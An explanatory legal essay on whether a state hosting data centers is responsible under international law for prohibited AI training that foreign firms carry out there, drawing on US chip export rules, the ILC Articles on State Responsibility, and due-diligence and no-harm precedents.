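# Is a state responsible for prohibited AI training that foreign firms carry out in its data centers?

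## What situation raises the question, and which legal ideas does it need?

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation to other states and what it must do afterwards. Companies often train artificial intelligence (AI) models on computers in other countries. If an international agreement prohibited a training run, would the country hosting the computers be responsible for failing to prevent or report it, and what would its officials need to have known? No treaty in force limits the size of AI training, so part of any answer must be conditional.

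### Chinese firms and rented chips in Southeast Asia

The United States forbids the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, especially those designed by the American company Nvidia. Some Chinese developers therefore rent these chips in countries where Nvidia may sell them. Jacobs, relaying Financial Times reporting in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, writes that Alibaba and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) have steadily moved training of their latest language models to data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia since April 2025. The data centers' non-Chinese operators keep legal control of the chips and lease out the capacity, often for long terms. Only portions of the large training runs take place abroad, and DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had bought enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans to keep training in China.

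ByteDance and a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, plan to use about 500 Nvidia Blackwell computing systems in Malaysia, with about 36,000 B200 chips in total, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, an account of a Wall Street Journal report. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wants it for research and development and to meet demand from customers outside China. Aolani has leased ByteDance servers with older H100 chips in Malaysia since February 2025, and says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them. A group of investors, including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A single cluster can therefore involve American chips, a Malaysian site, a Chinese customer and a provider owned through other jurisdictions.

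Both reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and the one about Aolani describes a plan. Neither gives the size of any training run that took place.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to data centers abroad would supply about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. Roughly three quarters of the overseas share is in Southeast Asia, which would put some 18% of China's computing capacity on the territory of a handful of governments there. These figures come from a Deutsche Welle report carried by the Brazilian news site iG. The institute warns that the quantity is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses, and Chinese companies disclose very little. The estimate also measures capacity, not how much of it is used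 for training. Some rented chips may only answer requests from people using a finished model.

### The position under US export law

Until November 2026 the industry treated such renting as lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export rules, had advised that a company selling computing capacity does not ship its customer any of the goods, software or technology those rules cover. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice. An October 2023 rule forbade exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly extend those words to rented computing, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have been stricter,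 but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. Instead, it warned that BIS would regard the supply of chips to data centers that train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, now requires a BIS licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to give certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million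 units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, so the Aolani cluster would be about 100 times the threshold.

The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that later begins to serve such a customer needs authorisation for the change of use, and data centers that were serving one before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. BIS will decide applications case by case, so operators can still rent to these customers with permission.

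BIS also maintains that some of the earlier renting was unlawful. WilmerHale reports that BIS reads an existing rule as already covering cases where the Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. The companies considered the older leases lawful, and BIS had published no general ban on them, so it is safest to describe the legality of some as disputed.

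Congress has not settled the matter either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department express authority over access to restricted technology through the cloud. According to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the bill was still waiting for the Senate in mid-November, and some Chinese companies had begun asking data center operators abroad about reserving capacity before any restriction arrived. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power, so WilmerHale finds it unclear whether the bureau can impose all of its new rule without such a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe another attempt, still undecided on 1 December, to attach chip restrictions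 to the annual defence bill. One proposed text would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

The American rules have limited bearing on the host country's responsibility because they are one state's domestic law. An operator in Malaysia that ignores them may face American penalties, but that does not put Malaysia in breach of international law. The rules apply based on where a chip comes from and where the customer has its headquarters, and with a licence they would permit a training run of any size. China rejects the new rule altogether, and its foreign ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction", as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports. Malaysia's own permit requirement of July 2025 covers the physical transfer of American chips out of the country, so it does not apply to a lease under which the chips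 stay there.

### What a training run is, and who takes part

Training is the process that gives a model its abilities. The developer starts with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feeds it text or other data in batches. After each batch, the computers measure the error in the model's predictions and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run is this process from beginning to end. For a large model, it uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months.

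Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. About two of the six are used to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) FLOP, or nearly 10^26.

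This total differs from the American rule's "total processing performance," which measures how much computing power a customer can use at a given moment. FLOP, as used here, measures the amount of computation done. A modest cluster running for a year can do as much computation as a huge one running for a month, so a government that controls access to large clusters does not necessarily control large training runs.

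In an arrangement like ByteDance's, the customer orders the run, supplies the data and code, and controls the process over a network. The compute provider owns or operates the chips and rents them out. The host state is where the data center is located, and the home state is where the firm directing the training is based. Foreign-directed training is training that a firm or government orders and controls from outside the host state. Prohibited training is training that an international agreement forbids, for instance because the run exceeds a limit on total computation. In the Aolani plan, ByteDance is the customer, Aolani is the compute provider, Malaysia is the host state and China is the home state. None of that training would be prohibited in this sense.

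The host state may have no part in the contract and no interest in the model, but the data center is on its territory. As a rule, only its officials have the legal authority to enter the building, inspect the machines or cut off the power, and other governments need its permission. A scheme to limit training would therefore rely on host states for enforcement, which raises the question of their responsibility.

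### The legal ideas

A state's international obligations come mainly from treaties and from custom. A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it, while custom binds states generally, including those that never signed anything on the subject. A customary rule exists where states follow a practice widely and consistently because they regard it as legally required. States have no general practice of capping AI training, so a numerical limit would have to come from a treaty. Custom does include the no-harm rule, under which a state may not let its territory be used to cause significant harm to other states, but it is much harder to say whether that rule covers training a model.

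International lawyers distinguish primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do. For example, states must respect embassies and must not poison a shared river, and a future agreement might require them to allow no AI training run above a certain size. Secondary rules determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what follows, such as a duty to stop and to repair the damage. The same secondary rules would apply to limits on AI training as to rules on shared rivers, unless states agreed on special ones.

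The standard statement of the rules on state responsibility is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (ILC) completed in 2001. The ILC is the United Nations body of jurists that codifies and develops international law. The UN General Assembly took note of the Articles that December, but states have never turned them into a treaty. International courts nonetheless rely on many of them as accurate statements of customary international law.

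Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when international law treats it as the state's own. Because conduct can be an omission as well as an action, an accuser could make two different claims against a host state. It might argue that the training itself was the state's act, but attribution would be difficult because a private foreign company did the training. Or it might complain about the officials who did nothing. A ministry's inaction is clearly the state's own conduct, so attribution is easy, and the dispute would be about whether any rule obliged the ministry to act.

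Article 2 does not mention knowledge, intention or damage because, according to the ILC's commentary, whether a state must have known something, or whether anyone must have suffered harm, depends on the primary rule at issue. So the law of state responsibility has no single test of knowledge to apply to data centers. The test has to come from the obligation that the host state is said to have broken.

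Primary rules also differ in how much they demand. An obligation of result requires the state to achieve a stated outcome. For example, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy the chemical weapons they possess, and a party that tries hard but still has a stockpile after the deadline has not complied. An obligation of conduct requires the state to make proper efforts. The International Court of Justice held in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, that the duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it is not responsible merely because genocide happens anyway. The usual standard for judging those efforts is due diligence, or reasonable care in the circumstances. A host state under an obligation of result could be in breach because a forbidden training run took place. Under an obligation of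 conduct, the first question would be what its authorities did and could have done.

### An invented case

An invented case illustrates these ideas. Firm F is a private company headquartered in State D. It rents 36,000 advanced chips from P, a private compute provider, in P's data center in State H, and trains a model on them. F's engineers control the run remotely from State D, while P keeps the machines powered, cooled and connected. P acquired the chips lawfully, and no export rule prohibits the lease.

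Several states, including H and D, are parties to an agreement that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. F's run exceeds that limit, which a cluster of this size can reach within weeks. State H's authorities do not stop the run or report it to the other parties.

Both the agreement and its limit are invented. The number of chips comes from the ByteDance–Aolani plan, but F, P and the two states do not represent the real companies and countries. The facts so far do not establish what the agreement requires of a host state, or what State H's officials knew or could have found out about the run.

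## When would the training count as the host state's own act?

Another party to the agreement might claim that the training run was State H's own act, so that State H itself broke the 10^26 FLOP limit. That party would then not need to show that State H had a separate duty to supervise private firms. Under international law, what private people and companies do is by default not the act of the state where they do it. Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility list the exceptions. Articles 4, 5, 7, 8 and 11 could matter for a data center. The others deal with officials whom one state lends to another, people who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed, and rebels who win.

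An accuser must first identify whose conduct it wants to attribute. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, writes that attribution always starts from what people did or failed to do, since a state cannot act by itself. She is discussing military systems, but the point also applies to a training run, in which machines compute for weeks with little human involvement. A rule may attribute the work of P's technicians to State H without attributing the work of F's engineers to it.

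### State bodies and companies with public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, the armed forces and local governments, and it makes no difference whether the organ is governing or doing business. Suppose State H's science ministry ran a national computing center as one of its departments. If the center's staff trained a model above the limit, the training would be State H's own act. If they rented the machines to F and F's engineers did the training, State H would only have supplied the computing. That would break the agreement only if the agreement also forbids hosting such training.

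Article 7 extends the rule to officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders, provided they act in their official capacity. If an inspector takes a bribe from P and certifies the run as compliant, the false certification therefore counts as State H's act, although the training still does not.

A company that is not a state organ under domestic law can also count as one if it depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. The International Court of Justice accepted this in its 2007 judgment in the Bosnian genocide case, so that governments could not escape responsibility by acting through nominally separate bodies, but it called such cases exceptional. P is a private company with its own reasons for leasing chips to F, so it clearly does not meet this test.

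Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's structure that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The ILC's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The guards' use of those powers counts as an act of the state, but the company's ticket sales and carriage purchases do not. Whether a company is privately or state owned does not determine whether Article 5 applies.

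Renting out chips is closer to selling tickets than to exercising public power. But under a future agreement, governments might hand some of the supervision to compute providers. If State H's law authorised P to certify runs as lawful on the government's behalf, or to order other companies to stop theirs, P would be exercising public power when it did so. A wrong certificate from P could then be State H's act. A duty to check customers' identities, like the one many governments place on banks, would probably not be enough, because a bank that inspects a passport is obeying the law and has no public authority over the customer.

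### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 applies to private parties that are in fact acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simplest case. If State H's defence ministry hired F to train a model above the limit, F's training would be State H's act, even though F is a private foreign company. Control is harder to establish, and the leading decision on it concerned a war.

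In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, armed rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua argued that the United States had recruited, organised, paid and commanded the contras, so that their killings and kidnappings were American acts. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1986. It held that American participation in financing, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operation as a whole was not enough to make the abuses American acts, even if that participation had been decisive. General control over a force that depended heavily on the United States was not enough either, because the contras could have committed the abuses without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred.

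In the same judgment, the Court did attribute the mining of Nicaraguan ports in early 1984 to the United States, because the people who laid the mines worked for an American agency or on its instructions, under the supervision of American agents. The Court also considered a manual that the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied to the contras in 1983, which advised "neutralizing" judges and local officials. It held that the United States had, by its own conduct in producing and distributing the manual, encouraged unlawful acts, and it did not need to decide whether the contras had committed any.

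In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in its judgment on Duško Tadić. It held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. A state had to help plan or coordinate the group's military activity as well as fund it, but did not have to control each operation. The International Court of Justice declined to follow this in 2007 and kept the effective control test. The choice between the tests would rarely matter for a data center, because a host government that has no part in planning F's training would not meet either test.

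This explains why a government's ordinary ties to a data center do not make it responsible for what customers do there. Suppose State H's sovereign wealth fund owned 60% of P. The fund could appoint P's directors, which would give it general control of P, but F's engineers would still decide what to train and for how long. The ILC's commentary treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise public powers or the state uses its ownership specifically to achieve a particular result. If ministers used the fund's votes to make P accept a run that they knew was over the limit, P's supply of the chips would probably become State H's act. F's training would still not be State H's act, because nobody in its government would have instructed F.

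A subsidy is even weaker evidence. State H might have attracted the data center with free land, a tax holiday and cheap electricity, and the project might have been impossible without them. These subsidies are a form of financing, which was not enough in Nicaragua's case, even assuming it was decisive.

State H does not instruct a firm to train a particular model, or control that training, merely by licensing it to build or operate a data center. But the decision to grant the licence is State H's own act under Article 4, because the ministry is an organ of the state. If the ministry had licensed this specific run, with the figure of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the application, an accuser could challenge the licence itself without having to attribute F's training to State H.

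State H's police can enter the building and cut off the power, but the ability to stop the run is not enough under Article 8, which requires the state to actually exercise control over the conduct. The United States could have withdrawn its money and weapons from the contras, and their dependence on that support still did not make their abuses acts of the United States. If the ability to intervene were enough, a state would be responsible for nearly every act on its territory, and little would remain of the general rule that private conduct is not attributed to the state. State H's power to stop the run is relevant to the other accusation, that its officials should have used it.

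### Adopting the run afterwards

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's own act later if, and to the extent that, the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The ILC drew on the case of the American hostages in Tehran. In 1980, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the United States embassy when militants seized it on 4 November 1979. The Court did not treat the attack itself as Iran's act, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state. But it held that the continuing occupation and the detention of the hostages became acts of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to prolong it.

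State H would have to go about as far to adopt F's run. Suppose its officials discover the run in the third week. If a minister says the country welcomes the investment, that endorses the run at most, and the ILC's commentary distinguishes endorsement from adoption. The case for adoption would be strong if the government declared the run a national project, ordered P to keep the machines on and arranged to receive a copy of the finished model. If officials do nothing about the run, the state may be breaching a duty to act, but it has not adopted the training.

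### If State D is behind the run

If State D's defence ministry told F to train the model and specified a size above the limit, F would be acting on State D's instructions. Under Article 8, the run would then be State D's act, wherever the chips were. Boutin sees no great difficulty in attributing AI development to a state when its organs or entities under its control carry it out. Attribution is harder when the orders are looser. If the ministry asked only for a capable model and F chose to exceed the limit, the question under the commentary would be whether the excess was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. A national plan that encourages companies to build large models would not count as an instruction for this run.

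Once the run is State D's wrongful act, Article 16 becomes relevant to State H. It makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state in committing an internationally wrongful act, and the International Court of Justice accepted in 2007 that it reflects customary law. It does not cover help given to a private firm acting for itself, so an accuser could not use it in the original version of the case, where F has no orders from State D.

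The help must also come from State H. P's lease is a private contract, and the usual attribution rules determine whether P's conduct counts as State H's. An accuser would have to identify an act by State H's officials, such as reserving scarce grid capacity for the run. Inaction is unlikely to be enough. In the 2007 judgment, the Court said that complicity in genocide requires a positive act of help, whereas a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide by failing to act. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, also regards complicity by omission as problematic.

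Article 16 also requires that the act would have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. State H meets this condition because it is a party to the agreement. A state outside the agreement would not, so it could knowingly help State D with a forbidden training run without incurring responsibility under Article 16. This is a considerable gap in a scheme that depends on the states where the chips are.

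Lawyers disagree about the state of mind that Article 16 requires. Its text mentions only "knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". The ILC's commentary adds that the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, which seems to require intent. State H's energy ministry may know that State D has ordered a run above the limit but care only about the electricity revenue. State H is then responsible if knowledge is enough, but perhaps not if it must also have wanted to help State D exceed the limit.

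One reason to require intent is that states constantly trade with and lend to each other, and a test of knowledge alone might make them responsible for very ordinary dealings. However, the adopted text does not contain the word "intent", and an assisting state can nearly always point to some innocent motive. Harriet Moynihan, a British international lawyer, has defended a middle position. She argues that if a state is virtually certain its help will serve the wrongful act, it can be taken to intend that act, whatever it hoped to gain. On that view, State H's interest in revenue would be no defence.

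Boutin reads Article 16 as requiring actual knowledge. In her example, a state gives an ally AI-generated target suggestions and becomes responsible once it is aware, perhaps because of repeated mistakes, that the ally is using them unlawfully. Likewise, State H might be unaware of State D's role in a first training run but find it hard to deny knowledge by the third. Under this reading of Article 16, it is not enough that State H should have known, although that may be enough if it is accused of failing to prevent the training.

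Even without Article 16, State D and State H can both be responsible in connection with the same run, State D for directing a prohibited run through F, and State H for its authorities' failure to stop or report it, if the agreement required them to act. An accuser can bring the claim against State H even if it cannot prove who was behind F, for example because F's contract with a defence ministry is secret.

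### Whether carelessness could make the run State H's own

Some scholars think the attribution rules are too lenient on states and would give due diligence a larger role. Mackenzie-Gray Scott accepts that due diligence is conventionally understood as part of the primary rules, where it is the standard for judging a state's efforts under a particular duty. He proposes that it could also be a secondary rule that would apply generally in deciding whether a state is responsible for the conduct of private actors.

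His argument rests partly on how the ILC worked. It created several of its general Articles by taking an idea from the primary rules of particular fields and restating it in general form. Early drafts on state responsibility discussed due diligence as though it might be treated the same way, but the final text contains no such provision. Mackenzie-Gray Scott would now add one, drawing on environmental law, human rights law, the domestic law of negligence and other fields. He quotes a British Foreign Office instruction to consuls from the drafting history, which the British Minister in Mexico passed on in 1913. Britain did not regard a government as liable for damage by insurgents it could not control, unless the government had been negligent and might have prevented the damage. The instruction shows that the link between negligence and responsibility is old, but it fits the conventional view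 equally well, as a description of a government's duty to protect foreigners.

In a related proposal, Chircop (2018) argues that due diligence would be a better standard of attribution for cyber operations, where the ordinary rules often fail because it is hard to prove who carried out an attack. This reason is less persuasive for a data center, where P has a lease that names F, although it may still be unclear which government is behind F.

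The proposals would matter most if an agreement were badly drafted, for example if it forbade each party to conduct training above the limit but had no provision on private firms. On the conventional view, State H's failure to supervise F would not breach that agreement, and an accuser would have to look for a duty in customary international law. If a lack of due diligence could make a state responsible for private conduct in general, State H might be responsible for F's run despite that gap.

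The amount of compensation could also change. In the Janes case, which a US–Mexican claims commission decided in 1925, Mexican authorities had failed to pursue the known killer of an American mine superintendent. The commission refused to treat Mexico as a participant in the murder. It awarded the family $12,000 for the distress caused by the authorities' inaction, which it distinguished from the loss caused by the killing. Mackenzie-Gray Scott notes that whether a state is responsible directly or indirectly also affects which countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state may take in response) would be proportionate.

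Defenders of the conventional view reply that nobody can judge whether State H was diligent without knowing what it was supposed to prevent, and only a primary rule can specify that. The required effort also varies between fields, and some obligations do not excuse a state for having made a reasonable effort, so a general rule about negligence would fit them poorly. Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, separates a state's responsibility for negligence from its responsibility for private conduct attributed to it. Their effects can still overlap. According to the ILC's commentary, as Boutin quotes it, a state may be responsible for the effects of private conduct that it failed to take necessary measures to prevent. An accuser relying on the conventional rule can therefore still seek compensation for harm that the firm caused, if it can connect that harm to the state's failure.

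The ILC added due diligence to its programme of work in 2025 and appointed the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings to lead the study, according to the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2025). ILC member Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, agreed with her in July that it was too early for a categorical position on whether due diligence is primary or secondary. He nonetheless gave two reasons that favour the conventional view that it is primary. Due diligence grew out of ideas of fault and negligence that the ILC discarded from the secondary rules, and most states that made submissions in the International Court of Justice's recent climate change proceedings associated it with primary obligations. He also wanted the next report to clarify whether due diligence affects attribution or Article 16. The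 ILC could therefore still give due diligence a wider role, but for now Mackenzie-Gray Scott's rule is a proposal for changing the law.

On the facts as first given, none of the exceptions applies to F's run. P is a private company without public powers, State H's government neither ordered the training nor adopted it, and F is not acting for State D. The training is therefore F's conduct, not State H's. State H can still be responsible for its officials' failure to stop or report the run if a treaty or a customary rule required them to act.

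## Where does the duty to prevent harm from one's territory come from?

If the agreement requires State H's officials to act, another party can rely on it. Otherwise, or if the accuser never joined the agreement, a claim about the officials' inaction must rest on customary international law, where the strongest basis is probably the no-harm rule. That rule developed from a few disputes, none of which involved anything like a data center.

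### The island of Palmas

Palmas, now the Indonesian island of Miangas, is about two miles long and lies between Indonesia and the Philippines. When the United States took over the Philippines from Spain in 1898, it assumed that Palmas was included. An American general who visited in 1906 found the Dutch flag flying there. The United States and the Netherlands asked the Swiss jurist Max Huber to decide the dispute as sole arbitrator, and in April 1928 he awarded the island to the Netherlands.

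The United States relied partly on Spain's discovery of the island. Huber held that discovery without later acts of government could not prevail over the long and peaceful Dutch exercise of authority. Lawyers still cite his explanation that sovereignty gives a state the exclusive right to act as a state within its territory, and with it a duty to protect the rights of other states there, including the rights they claim for their citizens. If a government kept other states out but did not protect those rights itself, foreigners there would have no government to protect them.

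No one had complained of harm coming from Palmas. Huber mentioned the duty to explain why title to land depends on governing it, so he did not need to say what a state must know or how hard it must try. He therefore gave a reason for the duty but said very little about what it requires. His reason fits data centers rather well, because only State H can protect other governments' rights inside P's building, which they cannot inspect without its consent.

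### A warship built in England

The duty is older than Huber's award. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces it to nineteenth-century state practice and arbitrations on neutrality and on the protection of foreigners and their property. The best-known of these arbitrations is the Alabama case. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a cruiser for agents of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. The American minister in London gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but it had sailed by the time officials tried to detain it in July 1862. It took on guns outside Britain, was named the Alabama, and captured or sank about sixty northern ships.

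In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain agreed to let arbitrators judge its conduct by a rule about neutral governments. The rule required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship if the government had reasonable ground to believe the ship would fight a country with which it was at peace. The arbitrators found that Britain had not used due diligence, and in 1872 they ordered it to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the Alabama and other Confederate cruisers.

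The Alabama arbitration resembles the invented case in outline, because a private business on a state's territory did work for a foreign customer and the government was held responsible for its own failure to stop it. But the duty belonged to the law of neutrality in wartime, and the arbitrators applied it because the treaty required them to. Britain stated in the treaty that it did not believe the duty had been part of international law when the Alabama sailed.

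### The Trail smelter

The decision lawyers cite most often for the no-harm rule concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. A private firm, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, owned the smelter. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two stacks more than 400 feet high and increased production. By 1930 the smelter was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur from its ores each day, in the form of sulphur dioxide. The wind carried the gas down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it burned crops and damaged timber.

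In 1928 the two governments took the complaints to the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian body that mostly dealt with shared waters. In 1931 it recommended a payment of $350,000 for all damage before 1932. The fumes continued, and the United States was not satisfied. In a convention of April 1935, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and the two governments referred the rest of the dispute to a tribunal with an American member, a Canadian member and a Belgian chairman. The tribunal had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington since 1 January 1932 and how much compensation was due. It also had to decide whether the smelter should refrain from causing damage in future, and under what controls it should operate.

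The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In its first award, in April 1938, the tribunal granted $78,000 for the period up to October 1937: $62,000 for cleared land and $16,000 for uncleared land, where the loss was mainly timber. It rejected the claims for livestock, property in the town of Northport and local businesses, because the United States had not proved these losses or because they were too indirect. It also ordered a trial period in which scientists would study how the gas travelled.

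In its final award, in March 1941, the tribunal found no further damage after October 1937 and considered how to prevent future harm. It could find no international decision on air or water pollution, so it relied on suits that American states had brought in the US Supreme Court. In one of them, Missouri complained about sewage from Chicago, and in 1906 the Court required serious injury and full proof. In 1907 the Court sided with Georgia against copper works in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying Georgia's forests.

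The Trail Smelter tribunal concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies only when the case is of "serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

"Serious consequence" excludes the ordinary nuisances that neighbours have to put up with. The tribunal discussed a Swiss case in which one canton tried to close another's shooting range because the shooting endangered its territory. The Swiss court stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume after the range was improved, and said that demanding no danger at all went too far. "Clear and convincing evidence" is an American standard of proof that requires a claimant to show more than that its account is probably true, but not to remove all reasonable doubt.

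The tribunal also held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, even apart from the convention. A lawyer today would put this differently, because the smelter belonged to a private company and none of the exceptions on attribution applied. But the tribunal explained that it meant the Canadian government had to see to it that the smelter operated in line with Canada's obligations. This duty concerns the government's own conduct, and an accuser would need to rely on a similar duty against State H.

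To prevent further damage, the tribunal limited how much sulphur dioxide the smelter could release each hour. The limit varied with the growing season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air, and the company had to run instruments to measure these conditions. Compensation would be due for any further damage from the fumes, even if the company had obeyed every limit. The tribunal therefore demanded more than reasonable care, which complicates the common description of Trail Smelter as a due diligence case.

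The Trail Smelter award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, chiefly because Canada had already accepted liability by treaty. It had agreed to pay for the earlier damage and to pay whatever the tribunal awarded for the later damage. So nobody argued before the tribunal that a state is free to let a private firm pollute a neighbouring state, and the tribunal did not have to rule on that argument. The treaty also required the tribunal to apply American law and practice alongside international law, so it had an authority to rely on US Supreme Court cases that an ordinary international court would lack. And since liability was settled, the tribunal never examined what Canadian officials had known about the fumes or could have done to stop them.

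Later accounts tend to state the principle from the Trail award more broadly than the tribunal did. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, presents it as a ban on letting one's territory cause significant injury to another state or to people there. The tribunal's principle covered only injury from fumes, and only where the case was of "serious consequence". But states later accepted a broader duty themselves. In the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, they recognised a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that a general obligation to this effect is part of international law. The environmental duty now rests on that acceptance, so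 it would still hold even if every criticism of the Trail award were correct.

### The 2001 Prevention Articles

In 2001, the ILC completed both the Articles on State Responsibility and the Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities. The Prevention Articles contain primary rules on what a state must do about a risk. The General Assembly commended them to governments in 2007, but states have not turned them into a treaty.

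Article 1 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm limits them to activities that international law does not prohibit and that involve a risk of causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". For example, a state may host a chemical plant beside a shared river, but it has to manage the danger to the country downstream.

The Prevention Articles cover only activities that are not prohibited. The ILC limited them this way because it had separated the project from its work on state responsibility to deal with losses that lawful activities cause. The Articles may still cover F's run, even though the agreement forbids it. The ILC noted in its commentary that a state which relies on the Articles can still argue later that the activity was unlawful. It would also be odd if a ban on a dangerous activity reduced the host state's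 duty to guard against the danger.

The words "physical consequences" exclude harm caused by economic or financial policy. If State H opens the gates of a dam and floods a town across the border, the harm is physical. But the Prevention Articles do not apply if its central bank raises interest rates and the neighbour's currency collapses, even if people there suffer more than they would from a flood.

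Article 2 defines harm as harm to people, property or the environment, and it can be transboundary even if the two states have no common border. Risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so a nuclear power station can qualify even though an accident is very unlikely. According to the commentary, "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. This threshold is lower than the one in Trail Smelter.

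Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's (ILC) articles on the prevention of transboundary harm, the state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least to minimise the risk. The ILC treated this as an obligation of conduct. The state must take the precautions expected of a good government, and these must increase with the danger. It must also act on a risk before any harm occurs, which is earlier than in Trail Smelter, where the tribunal required clear proof of injury.

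### One duty or several?

Few lawyers doubt that states must take care to prevent significant environmental damage to one another. The International Court of Justice has applied that duty to a pulp mill on a shared river and, in its 2025 advisory opinion, to climate change. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty is part of a wider one covering all kinds of activity or a rule of environmental law that happens to resemble some rules in other fields.

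The wider duty usually takes its wording from the Court's Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, under which no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The test in Trail Smelter concerns harm instead, and a state can suffer harm without any infringement of its rights, or an infringement without harm. For example, a factory in State H that ruins a foreign industry by undercutting its prices causes serious harm but infringes no right, because states have no general right to be spared competition. If agents of a third country cross from State H into its neighbour and secretly seize a suspect, they violate the neighbour's sovereignty even if they damage nothing.

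In September 2025, Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's study of due diligence, asked government lawyers at the Council of Europe which rights would trigger a duty not to harm the rights of other states. Anyone accusing State H would have to answer that question before a judge could decide whether its officials had taken enough care.

Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias made an influential argument for a broad reading of the duty in a 2021 article on cyber operations in the European Journal of International Law, and developed it in a longer Oxford study. They thought lawyers were wasting their time debating whether a special rule of "cyber due diligence" had emerged, since a patchwork of existing duties already applied online. These include the Corfu Channel duty, the no-harm rule and states' human rights obligations, each of which requires states to take reasonable steps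 against certain harms. Coco and Dias therefore rely on several duties rather than a single general one. But some of these duties are not limited to a particular technology, so for a state that suddenly finds a new technology on its territory, they have much the same effect as a general duty.

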